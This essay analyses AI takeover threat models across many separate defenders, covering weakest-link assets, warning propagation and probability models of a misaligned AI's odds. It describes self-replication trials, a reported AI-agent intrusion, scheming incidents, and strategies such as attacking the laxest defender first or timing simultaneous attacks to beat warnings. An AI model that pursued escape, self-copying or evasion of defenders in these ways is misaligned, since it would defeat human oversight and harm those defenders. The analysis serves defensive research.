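# Many separate defenders and a misaligned AI that can pick the weakest

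## What changes when there is more than one defender

An AI takeover happens when an AI system gains so much power that people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Researchers usually call this "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses the term for cases in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain control only through extreme effort or sacrifice, or not at all. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some doubters argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities, and others argue that monitoring would catch and prevent dangerous behaviour.

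In practice, no single defender guards everything an AI might want, which complicates the argument from monitoring. The company that trained a model guards the model, cloud providers guard the computers it runs on, testing contractors guard the accounts they use to probe it, banks guard money, and states guard power grids and much else. Each has its own security staff and lawyers, and knows little of what the others have seen recently. When one of them catches an AI doing harm, the others may be safer as a result, or they may never hear of it.

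### What a misaligned AI would have to do

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Minor cases are not rare. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 183,000 publicly shared chatbot conversations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The review found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, the covert pursuit of an unwanted aim, between October 2025 and March 2026. These incidents fall far short of a takeover, and Bollinger and colleagues note that nobody had yet confirmed a real case of loss of control.

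For such incidents to lead to a takeover, an AI would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position from which it could do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out these conditions and lists the abilities: hiding its behaviour from overseers, carrying out long plans, copying itself to new hardware, and blocking other people's countermeasures. In February 2026 the report judged that AI agents could not yet work on their own for long enough. That judgement is now dated, because by November the evaluator METR was reporting that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes self-copying and resistance to shutdown among the early signs worth tracking. It adds that people could also cause loss of control deliberately,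 by releasing a system built to act independently.

An AI cannot do much with ability alone, because it also needs things that belong to other people, and some organisation guards each of them. It runs on somebody's computers. To keep running after its developer decides to switch it off, it needs a copy of its own model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model, which anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run) or continued access to a copy that someone else runs. It will probably also need money, passwords and eventually some control over the physical world.

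### A burglar and a street of shops

The terms for all this are easiest to learn from something ordinary, such as a burglar working along a street of shops at night.

Each shopkeeper is a *defender*, someone who guards something valuable (an *asset*) and decides alone on locks and on how to respond to a break-in. When the threat is an AI, a defender may be a company, a contractor or a government agency. The assets are cash and jewellery in the burglar's case, and in the AI's case anything it could use to gain power, such as model weights, computing power, money, credentials or control of infrastructure.

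*Detection* means noticing harmful activity, which a defender can do without knowing who is responsible. *Attribution* means establishing which AI system, run by whom, caused the activity. A company that sees a stolen password in use can lock the account without attributing anything. But the developer who could shut the AI off at its source will not do so until somebody works out that it is the developer's model.

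Suppose the jeweller now calls the baker, who bolts the back door before the burglar reaches it. This is *propagation*, which means that a detection at one defender reaches another in time, and in a form that changes what the other does. A call the next morning doesn't count as propagation, and neither does a prompt call that only tells the baker to be careful.

On the same street, an *indicator* is a trace that lets the shopkeepers see they face the same intruder, such as a white van with a dented door that both of them saw. The *laxest defender* is the one against whom the burglar has the best chance of succeeding before anyone notices, perhaps the florist with the cheap latch. If the florist's cellar shares a wall with the jeweller's, the burglar may break into the florist's shop only to reach the jeweller's, which makes the florist's shop a *stepping stone*. A *shared alarm* would be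 one bell wired to every shop, so that a single broken window stopped the burglar everywhere for the night. Real streets have no such alarm, but a good deal of optimism about AI depends on something like it.

### Two slogans from computer security

People who defend computer networks have long said that attackers have to be right only once while defenders have to be right every time, a problem they call the defender's dilemma. The Irish Republican Army made the same point in 1984, when it told the British government "we have only to be lucky once" after its bomb in a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher.

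Richard Bejtlich's blog post *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) describes the problem for computer networks. An intruder who breaks into one machine can usually take over the rest, so one victim is enough to compromise the whole enterprise. Much the same argument applies to AI. If a single route to takeover stays open, such as a badly protected weapons laboratory, good security on every other route will not prevent a takeover.

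Bejtlich wrote the post to argue the reverse, which the post calls the intruder's dilemma. An intruder leaves many traces, and the defender "only needs to detect one of the indicators" to start responding. The more machines the intruder takes, the more traces there are, so "the bigger the incident, the more likely someone is going to notice". David Bianco (2021), in *Five Lies and a Truth*, slides for a security talk, makes the case more fully and calls it the attacker's dilemma. Bianco objects that the older slogan covers only the moment of entry. After breaking in, the attacker must get every later stage right, while a defender who catches any one of them can stop the attack. An article in Security Magazine lists the opening stages (scouting the target, assembling tools, getting in) and notes that several more remain before the attacker gains anything.

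If this holds for AI, it is good news. A takeover would be a very large incident with many steps, so somebody ought to notice. An AI that could estimate the odds of being noticed might never try. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues for a roughly similar deterrent, in which an AI considering a takeover faces more uncertainty because people have credible means to contain it and society can bear the consequences of using them.

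In *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, Bianco revisits the attacker's dilemma for criminals who use AI agents. These agents can finish in minutes an attack that took people days or weeks, and can work on hundreds of machines at once. They may also leave more traces than a careful human would. Bianco concludes that the defender keeps the advantage, but only by acting at machine speed. These attackers are humans with AI tools, so the evidence applies to a misaligned AI only by analogy, though it is hard to see why an AI acting for itself would be slower.

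### Why both slogans need a single defender

The two slogans look like opposites, but Bejtlich states both about "the enterprise", meaning one organisation with one network. The defender's dilemma is plausible there because the machines trust one another, so an intruder with a foothold on one can reach the next. The intruder's dilemma is plausible there because whoever spots the intruder works for the same employer as everyone who has to respond, and management can order the whole network shut down.

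Even then, Bejtlich claims only that one detection lets the defender *initiate* a response, which is less than the slogan suggests because the response may still fail. Detection also depends on how much of the network the security team can see, and other departments often control that visibility.

Bianco's later article extends the defence from one organisation to all of them. It says that once a team has detected an AI-generated attack, defenders can "fingerprint, share, and block it globally". This describes a shared alarm, and most of the difficulty is in the sharing. Somebody has to choose to share the fingerprint and know whom to tell, and every other defender has to receive it, believe it and put the block in place. Bianco's slides from 2021 describe a more modest effect: a defender who spots an indicator and responds quickly forces the attacker to spend effort replacing it. The attacker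 can still continue, and it is doubtful how much the extra effort would set back an AI. In *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security*, Bianco concedes that slightly raising the cost of each attempt achieves little against an attacker who can make a thousand attempts for pennies, and recommends targeting what stays scarce, such as time and infrastructure that people have to rebuild by hand.

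### What several defenders change

When there are many defenders, one can detect an attack without the others learning of it. Security professionals want sharing to allow "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase from Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security that the US standards agency NIST quotes in its 2016 guide to sharing information about cyber threats. Much of the guide explains why this is hard. Organisations first have to trust each other, and their lawyers may restrict what they share. Shared security logs can reveal what a company is able to detect, which helps the next attacker. Governments often classify what they know, so many companies cannot use it.

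Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners from fields that seldom work together, including AI safety, network defence and open-source investigation. They conclude that the best place to spot a runaway AI agent is in the traffic to the few cloud companies whose hardware runs the most capable models. But they observe that those companies are not the ones now watching for AI safety risks, and that no single institution combines the different kinds of evidence.

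This also weakens Bejtlich's point about size. A large incident inside one company leaves many traces for one team to find, but the same incident spread over ten companies may look like ten small ones, none of them urgent. NIST lists connecting seemingly unrelated observations among the benefits of sharing information, and defenders who don't share go without that benefit.

Being caught once also doesn't necessarily stop an AI that has other places to run. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, or restart once people relax the containment. So responders have to remove the threat as well as halt it, which requires cooperation from defenders who may have noticed nothing wrong.

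All of that favours the AI, but having many defenders also works against it, which the defender's dilemma leaves out. A foothold at a payroll company does not give an AI a data centre or a power station unless it can reach one from there. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to function at global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electric power. Some of them might be enough for it to survive in one region. Gruetzemacher argues for this dependence without measuring it, but the general point is hard to dispute. A burglar who wants cash can take it from any till on the street, but one who wants what is in the bank vault needs a van from the garage and a cutting torch from the hardware shop, and may get caught at either. Whether a weak defender endangers everyone therefore depends partly on whether the AI can use what that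 defender guards instead of what others guard, or needs both.

The two effects also interact. If the AI must beat four defenders and each one shares what it sees, every step puts the whole plan at risk. If they share nothing, the AI must still beat all four, but a failure against one does little harm to its plan, and it can try again. Ordinarily, some warnings reach some people. NIST notes that organisations that act on a warning give some protection even to those that ignored it, because the threat has fewer ways to spread.

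### What an assessor needs to find out

The first step in judging whether a real group of defenders would stop a misaligned AI is to check what the least secure defender guards. If it holds a copy of a powerful model's weights, the AI may need little from anyone else beyond hardware to run them on, and excellent security elsewhere does little to help. Poor security at a defender that holds only a customer mailing list mostly endangers its customers.

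The AI must also be able to reach the weakest defender, which includes knowing who it is. NIST uses the term "threat shifting", borrowed from an earlier guide, for how adversaries respond to safeguards they *perceive*. One form is picking another target that is "not as well protected". An AI has to judge from outside who is weak, and it may reveal itself while finding out.

If one defender has already caught the AI, its warning may still reach a weaker defender too late. Bianco writes that an alert that comes an hour after the event is too late if the attack was over in minutes. He is discussing alerts inside one company. A warning between companies has further to go and usually passes through a legal department.

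A warning from another defender helps only if the recipient acts on it. NIST advises organisations to confirm that a warning is correct and relevant before acting, which is sensible but takes time. It also notes that outside information is useful only to a recipient equipped to use it. A defender who receives a warning still has to believe it, get someone to respond, and find a fix.

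## Listing the defenders and what each one guards

An assessor has to list every defender before working out what the laxest one guards. The table sorts defenders into six kinds. Some companies belong in more than one row. Google, for example, trains models and also rents out the computers they run on.

| Defender | What it guards | What a misaligned AI would gain | What the defender can see |
|---|---|---|---|
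| AI developers | The weights of their own models, and the internal systems where AI agents write code and run experiments | A copy of itself that the developer cannot switch off; influence over the next models | Nearly everything the AI does on the developer's own service, and nothing a copy does elsewhere |
| Outside testing firms | Accounts with early access to unreleased models; test environments | A way from a test onto the open internet; a model with fewer restrictions | Their own test runs, in detail |
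| Cloud providers | Computing power for rent; customers' stored data, sometimes including weights | Hardware to run copies on | Who pays, how busy the chips are and how much data moves, but seldom what the customer is running |
| Software hubs and package registries | Models and code that other people download | Free models; a way into every organisation that installs a tampered file | Accounts, uploads and downloads, but not what happens after a download |
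| Ordinary firms | Money, passwords, customer records, some servers | Funds and credentials, or a stepping stone to another target | Their own networks, if anyone is looking |
| States | Power grids, weapons, police and courts | Control over the physical world, and freedom from the one defender that can give the others orders | Intelligence and whatever companies report to them |

No defender in the table can follow an AI through a whole escape. The developer can't monitor a copy of its model once it runs on someone else's hardware, and the bank sees only a payment for computer time. The company that owns the hardware might notice a very large file arriving and chips running day and night, but honest customers produce the same signs. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists this overlap among the reasons an AI copying itself would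 be hard to spot.

### When one source is enough

An asset is *substitutable* if any one source will do. Rented computing power is the clearest example, because if nine cloud providers turn an AI away, it can still run on the tenth. Assets are *jointly needed* if the AI must have all of them. For example, it needs both model weights and hardware to run. Other assets matter only above a *threshold*. A few chips may keep one copy running, but a workforce of a million copies needs a great many, no matter who owns them.

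Economists had worked out the defenders' side of this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In a 1983 paper on public goods, *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident maintains one stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on the resident who does the least upkeep. He called this the *weakest-link* case. In the *best-shot* case, several batteries fire at one incoming missile, and the city survives if the best of them hits. Under *summation*, the usual textbook assumption, contributions add up. Scott Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* applied the same distinctions to problems between countries. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because the virus could spread again from the last country that had it. Deflecting an asteroid would take only one capable country,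 while slowing climate change depends on the total emissions of all countries.

When several defenders hold the same kind of asset and the AI needs it from only one, they face a weakest-link problem. The AI takes it from the least careful defender, and the care of the others is wasted. When the AI needs assets from all the defenders, they face a best-shot problem, because one defender who protects its asset blocks the plan however badly the rest do. Each extra defender the AI has to beat also lowers its odds.

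Threshold cases fall in between. Suppose five cloud companies each own a fifth of the world's AI chips, and the AI needs three fifths. It will target the three laxest companies, so it must be able to beat the third-laxest. Bringing the laxest company up to the standard of the second-laxest doesn't make that any harder. If chips leak in small lots from all the companies, the problem is closer to summation, because the total they lose matters.

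An asset's category can depend on the AI's plan. An AI may need very little hardware just to keep running. Air and colleagues tested small open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and put the cost of renting enough hardware for them at between one and eight dollars an hour. The largest open-weight models need far more. The files of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the recommended set-up uses 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an article on a report by the software nonprofit Mozilla. Most people who can download that model cannot run it. So for a strong AI, getting the hardware is a separate hurdle from getting the weights, even when the weights are free.

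Weights are harder to classify. If the AI wants a copy of itself, only its developer and whoever hosts the model can supply one, and the model cannot copy itself from inside a conversation. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a model cannot ordinarily read its own weights, although an agent with access to the right file system could copy the file that holds them. An AI that cannot reach the file could instead download another model's weights for free from a software hub and instruct that model to carry on its work. But it would then be trusting its plans to a model that is probably weaker and may not share its aims.

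### Copying, and surviving afterwards

In 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a threat in its own right. Developers had been treating an AI's ability to copy itself as a warning sign, but they have since given it less weight. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's safety policy originally listed this ability among those that would trigger stricter safeguards, and that the 2026 version leaves it out. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

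This ability has improved quickly. In tests published in May 2026, Air and colleagues told models to break into a deliberately weakened server and install a working copy of a model on it. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the best open-weight model succeeded 33% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 33% of the time, although it refused in more than half of its runs. The Anthropic and OpenAI models installed an open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights. In a separate trial, a small open-weight model received one instruction on a machine in Canada and copied itself in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened until the researchers stopped it.

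These trials were much easier than escaping would be. Each server had a single known kind of flaw and no defensive software, and the researchers told the model which server to attack. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips, which are rare on the open internet. The models were also following instructions. According to Air and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests, even as success rates there rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. However, the models in these trials date from early 2026 or before, and developers have since released stronger ones.

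An AI that has copied itself must still keep the copy running, and there is less evidence about whether it could. A copy on a stolen server lasts until the owner notices. Air and colleagues compare their copying time of 30 to 60 minutes with a 2024 estimate by the security company Mandiant that the median organisation takes ten days to detect an intruder. In ten days an AI could make many copies, if it could find enough servers. An AI that pays for its hardware may last longer, but it needs an income and a seller who does few checks on buyers. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests, covered copying, obtaining resources and persisting, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on 15 of its 20 groups of tasks. But it scored each skill separately and never had a model do the whole sequence. Making more copies also gives defenders more chances to detect the AI, which is the reason behind the intruder's dilemma.

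### The least careful developer

Suppose ten developers can each build an AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Nine test their models thoroughly and guard them well, but the tenth rushes, and its misaligned model escapes despite the others' care. Preventing escapes is therefore a weakest-link problem, and having more developers makes it worse, which is one reason some people favour a single AI project.

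On its own, though, this argument covers only the escape. It extends to takeover only if the escaped AI can do the rest without beating a strong defender. Other people guard the factories and power stations the AI would need, and they may have better AIs than the one that escaped.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, made a version of this reply in July 2025. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which misaligned AIs take over and kill most people. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI could cover the countryside in factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors and air filters to protect against the first AI's biological weapons.

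Much of the disagreement in the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) is about time. Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular plan of attack, but fears that a six-month lead would be too much to overcome, since the stronger AI might think of something the weaker one had missed. The researcher Tom Davidson disagrees, arguing that an AI takeover and building physical defences would both take years, so being six months behind should be tolerable.

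Both worry about a misaligned AI that is *ahead*. If the misaligned AI instead belongs to a careless developer near the back, the lead helps the defenders. Kokotajlo says it may be acceptable for some of the less powerful AIs to be misaligned as long as the most powerful ones are not.

That condition may fail. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, argued that several misaligned superintelligent AIs, with no aligned one among them, would probably work together to overthrow humanity and share the gains. Adding developers may not help, because they would all be training on similar data with similar methods and might make the same mistake, as the researcher Abram Demski noted.

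A commenter objected that one misaligned AI might do better by siding with humans against the others in return for a larger share. Thane Ruthenis answered that people could neither verify nor enforce such a bargain with an AI so much smarter than them. Finnveden agreed that cooperation among the AIs was not certain, but doubted that humanity would credibly offer one of them enough. The reply to the least-careful-developer argument therefore works only if at least one strong rival AI is on our side, or if the AIs distrust one another more than they want what we have.

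### What a head start is worth

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of timing in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligent AI will end up in control or several will coexist. In their model, two AIs reach a dangerous level of ability, the second after a lag, *L*. An attack takes time *A* to prepare and carry out, and a defence takes time *D*. An attack succeeds if it lands before the defence is ready.

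If the leader attacks, it starts on day 0 and strikes on day *A*. The other AI starts on day *L* and is safe from day *L* + *D*. So the leader wins if

*A* < *L* + *D*.

If the AI that is behind attacks, it cannot strike until day *L* + *A*, and the leader has been preparing since day 0. So the laggard wins only if

*L* + *A* < *D*.

In an invented example, the lag between two developers is 120 days, an attack takes 60 days and a defence takes 30. The leader's AI strikes on day 60, before the other AI is safe on day 150. The laggard's AI strikes on day 180, five months after the leader finished its defences, and would win only if defence took more than 180 days. In general, an AI from a trailing developer wins only if defence takes longer than attack by more than the lag.

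With more AIs in the model, the attacker has to divide its resources and outpace every one of its rivals separately. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that having more AIs favours defence. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend, because a rival may strike first.

The model helps show the direction of a lag's effect but is poor at predicting what would happen. It assumes that AIs do not bargain, so it does not cover Finnveden's coalition. In its simplest form it also assumes that every defender starts work at once, whereas a bank or a water company may not know there is anything to defend against. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves say that it suits conflicts between AIs and not conflicts between an AI and humanity, which would look more like a conventional war. It applies here only if the defenders have capable AIs of their own and use them.

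### How far behind the laxest developers are

Nobody publishes a ranking of developers by both how careless they are and how powerful their models are. The nearest thing is the capability gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones, because a developer that publishes its weights has stopped guarding them, and the AI doesn't have to steal them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that such a developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and that anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of powerful models does not appear to cover open ones so far.

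Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a public closed model first reached the score of today's best open one. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months.

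For an AI that has to get past defenders, hacking ability matters more than general ability, and the gap is wider in hacking. In a joint British and American government test in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. AISI found that the best open-weight models it tested were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives six to seven months as of October.

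Some of this gap is deliberate. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut its score on the company's own test from 90.5% to 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. So a developer can publish a model's weights without publishing everything the model could have learned, though even the reduced model beat its predecessor.

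In the timing model's terms, a misaligned AI built on the best open weights would start three to seven months behind, and would win only against defenders who need at least that much longer to defend than it needs to attack. Such defenders probably exist. Epoch AI reports that in October an open-weight model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, even though Firefox has a professional security team and updates itself. The Next Web relays the point that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital cannot do. An attacker that far behind seems much less likely to beat the leading developers and cloud companies, which have the strongest AIs and large security teams. The lag is therefore real protection if the AI would have to beat those companies too in order to take over, but very little if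 beating hospitals and small utilities would be enough.

All these gaps are measured from the day a closed model went on public sale. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true gap between the strongest AI and the best open-weight one is probably longer. But the strongest AI already exists inside a company, and perhaps in the accounts of an outside testing firm. If it is misaligned and escapes, it has no lag to make up. Careless developers may not stay behind, either. Kokotajlo expects the work of making an AI safe to delay a careful company by more than three months, which in a close race could put a careless one ahead.

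## Calculating the AI's chances with and without a shared alarm

A misaligned AI's chance of winning depends on what happens after a defender catches it, as well as on how many months behind it starts. A small probability model can show roughly how much the response to a catch matters. The model's numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured a real AI's chances against real defenders. They are useful only for comparisons, such as how far the AI's chance falls when defenders start warning one another.

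### One defender

Suppose the AI makes repeated attempts to break into a single company. Each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. With probability *d* the company detects the attempt and locks the AI out for good. Otherwise nothing happens, and the AI tries again. It wins if a success comes before a detection, which can happen on the first attempt, on the second after one uneventful attempt, and so on:

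*p* = *s* + (1 − *s* − *d*)*s* + (1 − *s* − *d*)²*s* + …

This series adds up to

*p* = *s*/(*s* + *d*).

If *s* is 3% and *d* is 7%, the AI's chance is 3/10, or 30%. It takes ten attempts on average to reach one of the two outcomes, but the attempts that end in neither don't affect the odds. Similarly, someone who rolls a die until it shows a one or a six is equally likely to end on either, however many other numbers come up first.

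So the number of attempts matters less than it seems. Bianco's attacker, who can make a thousand attempts for pennies, benefits only if they are hard to detect. An AI that halves both *s* and *d* by working more cautiously takes twice as long and still has a 30% chance. To do better, it has to raise *s* relative to *d*. If the company never looks for attempts, *d* is zero, and any AI that keeps trying will eventually get in.

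The formula assumes that *d* stays the same from one attempt to the next, and there is some evidence for this. *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (Spey and Rogozinski, 2024) describes a similar model, built with US Navy funding. An intruder moves towards a target while the defender has a fixed chance of spotting it at each step, and one detection ends the intrusion. If real intrusions work like that, short ones should be the most common, and each extra day should make an intrusion rarer by a constant factor. Records of more than 1,200 real intrusions fit this pattern fairly well, but they include only intrusions that somebody eventually detected. Spey and Rogozinski also had to fit the curve separately to intrusions reported in days, weeks, months and years, so the records don't support a single rate for all victims. The next step allows for this by giving each defender its own odds.

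### Five defenders who share nothing

Suppose there are five defenders, and each guards an asset that would be enough for the AI by itself. The AI's chances of success before detection are 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.02, so the first defender is the laxest. If they share nothing, an AI that one defender catches simply moves on to another. It fails only if all five catch it, so its chance of success is

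1 − (0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98) = 44.3%.

The AI's overall chance is well above the 30% it has against the laxest defender. The other four defenders look fairly safe one at a time, but together they add 14 percentage points. The AI's chance grows with the number of defenders. Ten more, each giving the AI only a 5% chance, would raise its overall chance to 66.6%.

### What a perfect alarm achieves

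Now suppose the five defenders share an alarm, so that any one detection stops the AI everywhere. The AI gets no second target if it fails at the first, so it should start with the laxest defender, where its chance is 30%. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) likewise assumes an attacker who can see how well each target is guarded and attacks the least guarded.

The AI can't improve on 30% by spreading its attempts across several defenders. Eventually one defender either detects the AI or loses its asset, and the chance of a loss rather than a detection is that defender's *p*. Any mixed plan therefore gives the AI a weighted average of the five chances, which can't exceed the largest, 30%. An AI that picked one defender at random would have a 10.4% chance.

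Perfect sharing therefore lowers the AI's chance only to 30%, its chance against the laxest defender alone. The alarm protects the other four as well as if they were impossible to break into, but it can't help whoever the AI attacks first, because nobody has detected anything yet. For the same reason, when everyone shares the alarm, the AI's chance stays at 30% with the ten extra defenders instead of rising to 66.6%.

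The AI's chance can't fall below 30% unless the laxest defender improves. Cutting that defender's figure from 0.30 to 0.10 lowers the AI's chance to 28.4% if nobody shares and to 10% with a perfect alarm. Two defenders are then tied for laxest, so under a perfect alarm neither can lower the AI's chance further by improving alone.

### Alarms that work some of the time

Real warnings fall between silence and a perfect alarm. Let each detection stop the AI everywhere with probability *q*. With probability 1 − *q* the warning fails, and the AI goes on to the next defender.

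Number the defenders from the laxest (1) to the strictest (5), and let *V*ᵢ be the AI's chance of eventual success when it is about to attack defender *i*. It can succeed there at once. Otherwise that defender detects it, and it needs the warning to fail before it can try the next one:

*V*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)(1 − *q*)*V*ᵢ₊₁, with *V*₆ = 0.

The calculation starts with the strictest defender, the fifth, and works backwards. An AI with only the fifth defender left has a 2% chance of succeeding. If *q* is 0.5, an AI with the fourth and fifth left has a chance of 5% + (95% × 50% × 2%), or about 6%. Adding the third defender raises this to 7.8%, adding the second raises it to 13.5%, and the full list gives 34.7%.

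A perfect alarm would cut the AI's chance of success from 44.3% to 30%. An alarm that works half the time provides about two-thirds of that benefit, rather than half, because it may get several chances to stop the AI.

Sharing also makes the order of attack matter. When nobody shares, the AI has a 44.3% chance whatever order it attacks the five defenders in. With *q* at 0.5, an AI that worked from the strictest defender to the laxest would have only an 8.2% chance, because a warning would usually stop it before it reached the easy target. The 34.7% figure is therefore for an AI that knows who is lax.

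### A race between the alarm and the next attack

Whether a warning stops the AI depends largely on whether the warning or the AI arrives first. People who guard nuclear sites have calculated such races for decades. Sandia National Labs' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* is a program that estimates the chance that guards will reach an intruder before the intruder finishes. According to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, the method divides the defenders' task into three steps. A sensor has to detect the intruder, a guard has to interpret the alarm correctly and contact the response force, and the force has to arrive in time. The model's *q* covers only the steps after detection, which are the communication and the response.

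Suppose for now that every detection leads to a warning, and that everyone who receives the warning shuts the AI out at once. The only remaining question is speed. Let the warning take *A* hours on average and the AI's next attack take *B* hours. If both times are exponential, meaning that the expected remaining wait is always the same however long the wait has already lasted, the warning arrives first with probability

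*q* = *B*/(*A* + *B*).

If the warning takes 72 hours on average and the attack takes 13, *q* is 13/85, or about 0.15, and the recursion gives the AI a 40.6% chance. Both averages are loosely based on the July 2026 intrusion at the software hub Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, AI agents went from one machine to administrative control of several clusters in under 13 hours. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reported that Hugging Face published a notice about three days after the activity ended.

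A three-day warning thus lowers the AI's chance by less than four percentage points, even though everybody eventually receives and acts on it. If only half of detections led to any warning, *q* would fall to about 0.08 and the AI's chance would be 42.3%. Faster warnings help much more. An average of 13 hours would make the race even and lower the AI's chance to 34.7%, and an average of one hour would lower it to 30.5%, nearly as good as a perfect alarm. But the benefit depends on how long warnings take relative to attacks. If warnings still took 72 hours and the AI needed only one hour for each attack, its chance would be 43.9%, and sharing warnings would be almost useless.

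The recursion slightly overstates the AI's chance because it starts a new race after each detection and leaves out any earlier warning that hasn't arrived yet. If those warnings are still counted, the first one may arrive during the AI's third or fourth attack, and the AI's chance with the 72- and 13-hour averages drops from 40.6% to 39.4%.

An AI with many copies can attack several defenders simultaneously. OpenAI advises organisations to expect attackers that pursue several avenues at once. If the AI could time all five attacks precisely enough to finish at the same moment, no warning would arrive in time, and it would have its full 44.3% chance of success. If it only started all five together, with the same averages and with old warnings still travelling, its chance would be about 35%. That is worse than attacking them one by one, starting with the laxest, because a strict defender might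 detect the AI early and the warning could reach the laxest defender while the attack there was still under way. Against an instant alarm, starting everywhere at once is no better than picking a target at random.

### When the AI needs more than one asset

The calculations so far assume that the AI needs only one success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for setting limits on AI risk, uses a formula that also covers plans with several necessary stages. It multiplies the chances of success at each stage, assuming that the earlier stages succeeded. For a stage with several possible routes, it uses the chance that at least one of them works.

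If the AI needs any two of the five assets, its chance without sharing is 7.2%. With a perfect alarm, it has to beat two defenders in a row undetected. Its best choice is the two laxest defenders, which gives it a 0.30 × 0.10, or 3%, chance. Sharing therefore cuts the AI's chance by more than half, compared with about a third when it needed only one asset.

If it needs all five, its chance without sharing is

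0.30 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.02,

or about 1.5 in a million. A perfect alarm doesn't change this figure, because one detection already ruins the plan.

That result depends on the lockout being permanent. Suppose the defenders share nothing and the AI can try once more against any defender that caught it, perhaps under a new account. Its chance of getting all five assets rises to about 36 in a million, which is still tiny but 24 times as large. With a perfect alarm there are no second chances, so the figure stays at 1.5 in a million.

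Multiplying also assumes that each contest ends in either a win or a loss. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) makes the same simplification and acknowledges that it misses partial successes, which can change the odds at later steps. An AI that fails to steal money from a bank may still get a list of the bank's suppliers and their passwords. That would give it a better chance against the next defender than the calculation shows.

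### Flaws that several defenders share

The most doubtful assumption is that the five contests are independent, so that we learn nothing about the AI's chances against the other defenders when it loses to one. Defenders buy software from the same suppliers and copy one another's practices, so a method that works against one may well work against the rest.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards against a dangerous AI. Each fails 10% of the time, and disaster happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, it is one in ten, the same as with a single safeguard.

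The five defenders can be linked in the same way. Suppose any method that beats a strict defender also beats every laxer one, while each defender's chance of being beaten stays the same. The AI then beats all five 2% of the time, at least two 10% of the time, and at least one 30% of the time.

| Assets the AI needs | Independent, no sharing | Independent, perfect alarm | Fully linked, with or without an alarm |
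|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 44.3% | 30% | 30% |
| Any two | 7.2% | 3% | 10% |
| Any three | 0.5% | 0.15% | 5% |
| All five | 1.5 in a million | 1.5 in a million | 2% |

Linked weaknesses lower the AI's chance when one asset is enough, because an AI that can't beat the laxest defender can't beat anyone else either. They raise its chance when it needs several assets, and raise it enormously when it needs all five. The argument they weaken most is therefore the reassuring one from the earlier sections, that a takeover would need help from many well-guarded places. The alarm makes no difference in the last column, because it is meant to stop an AI that has failed once from succeeding elsewhere, and in this case such an AI would fail everywhere else anyway.

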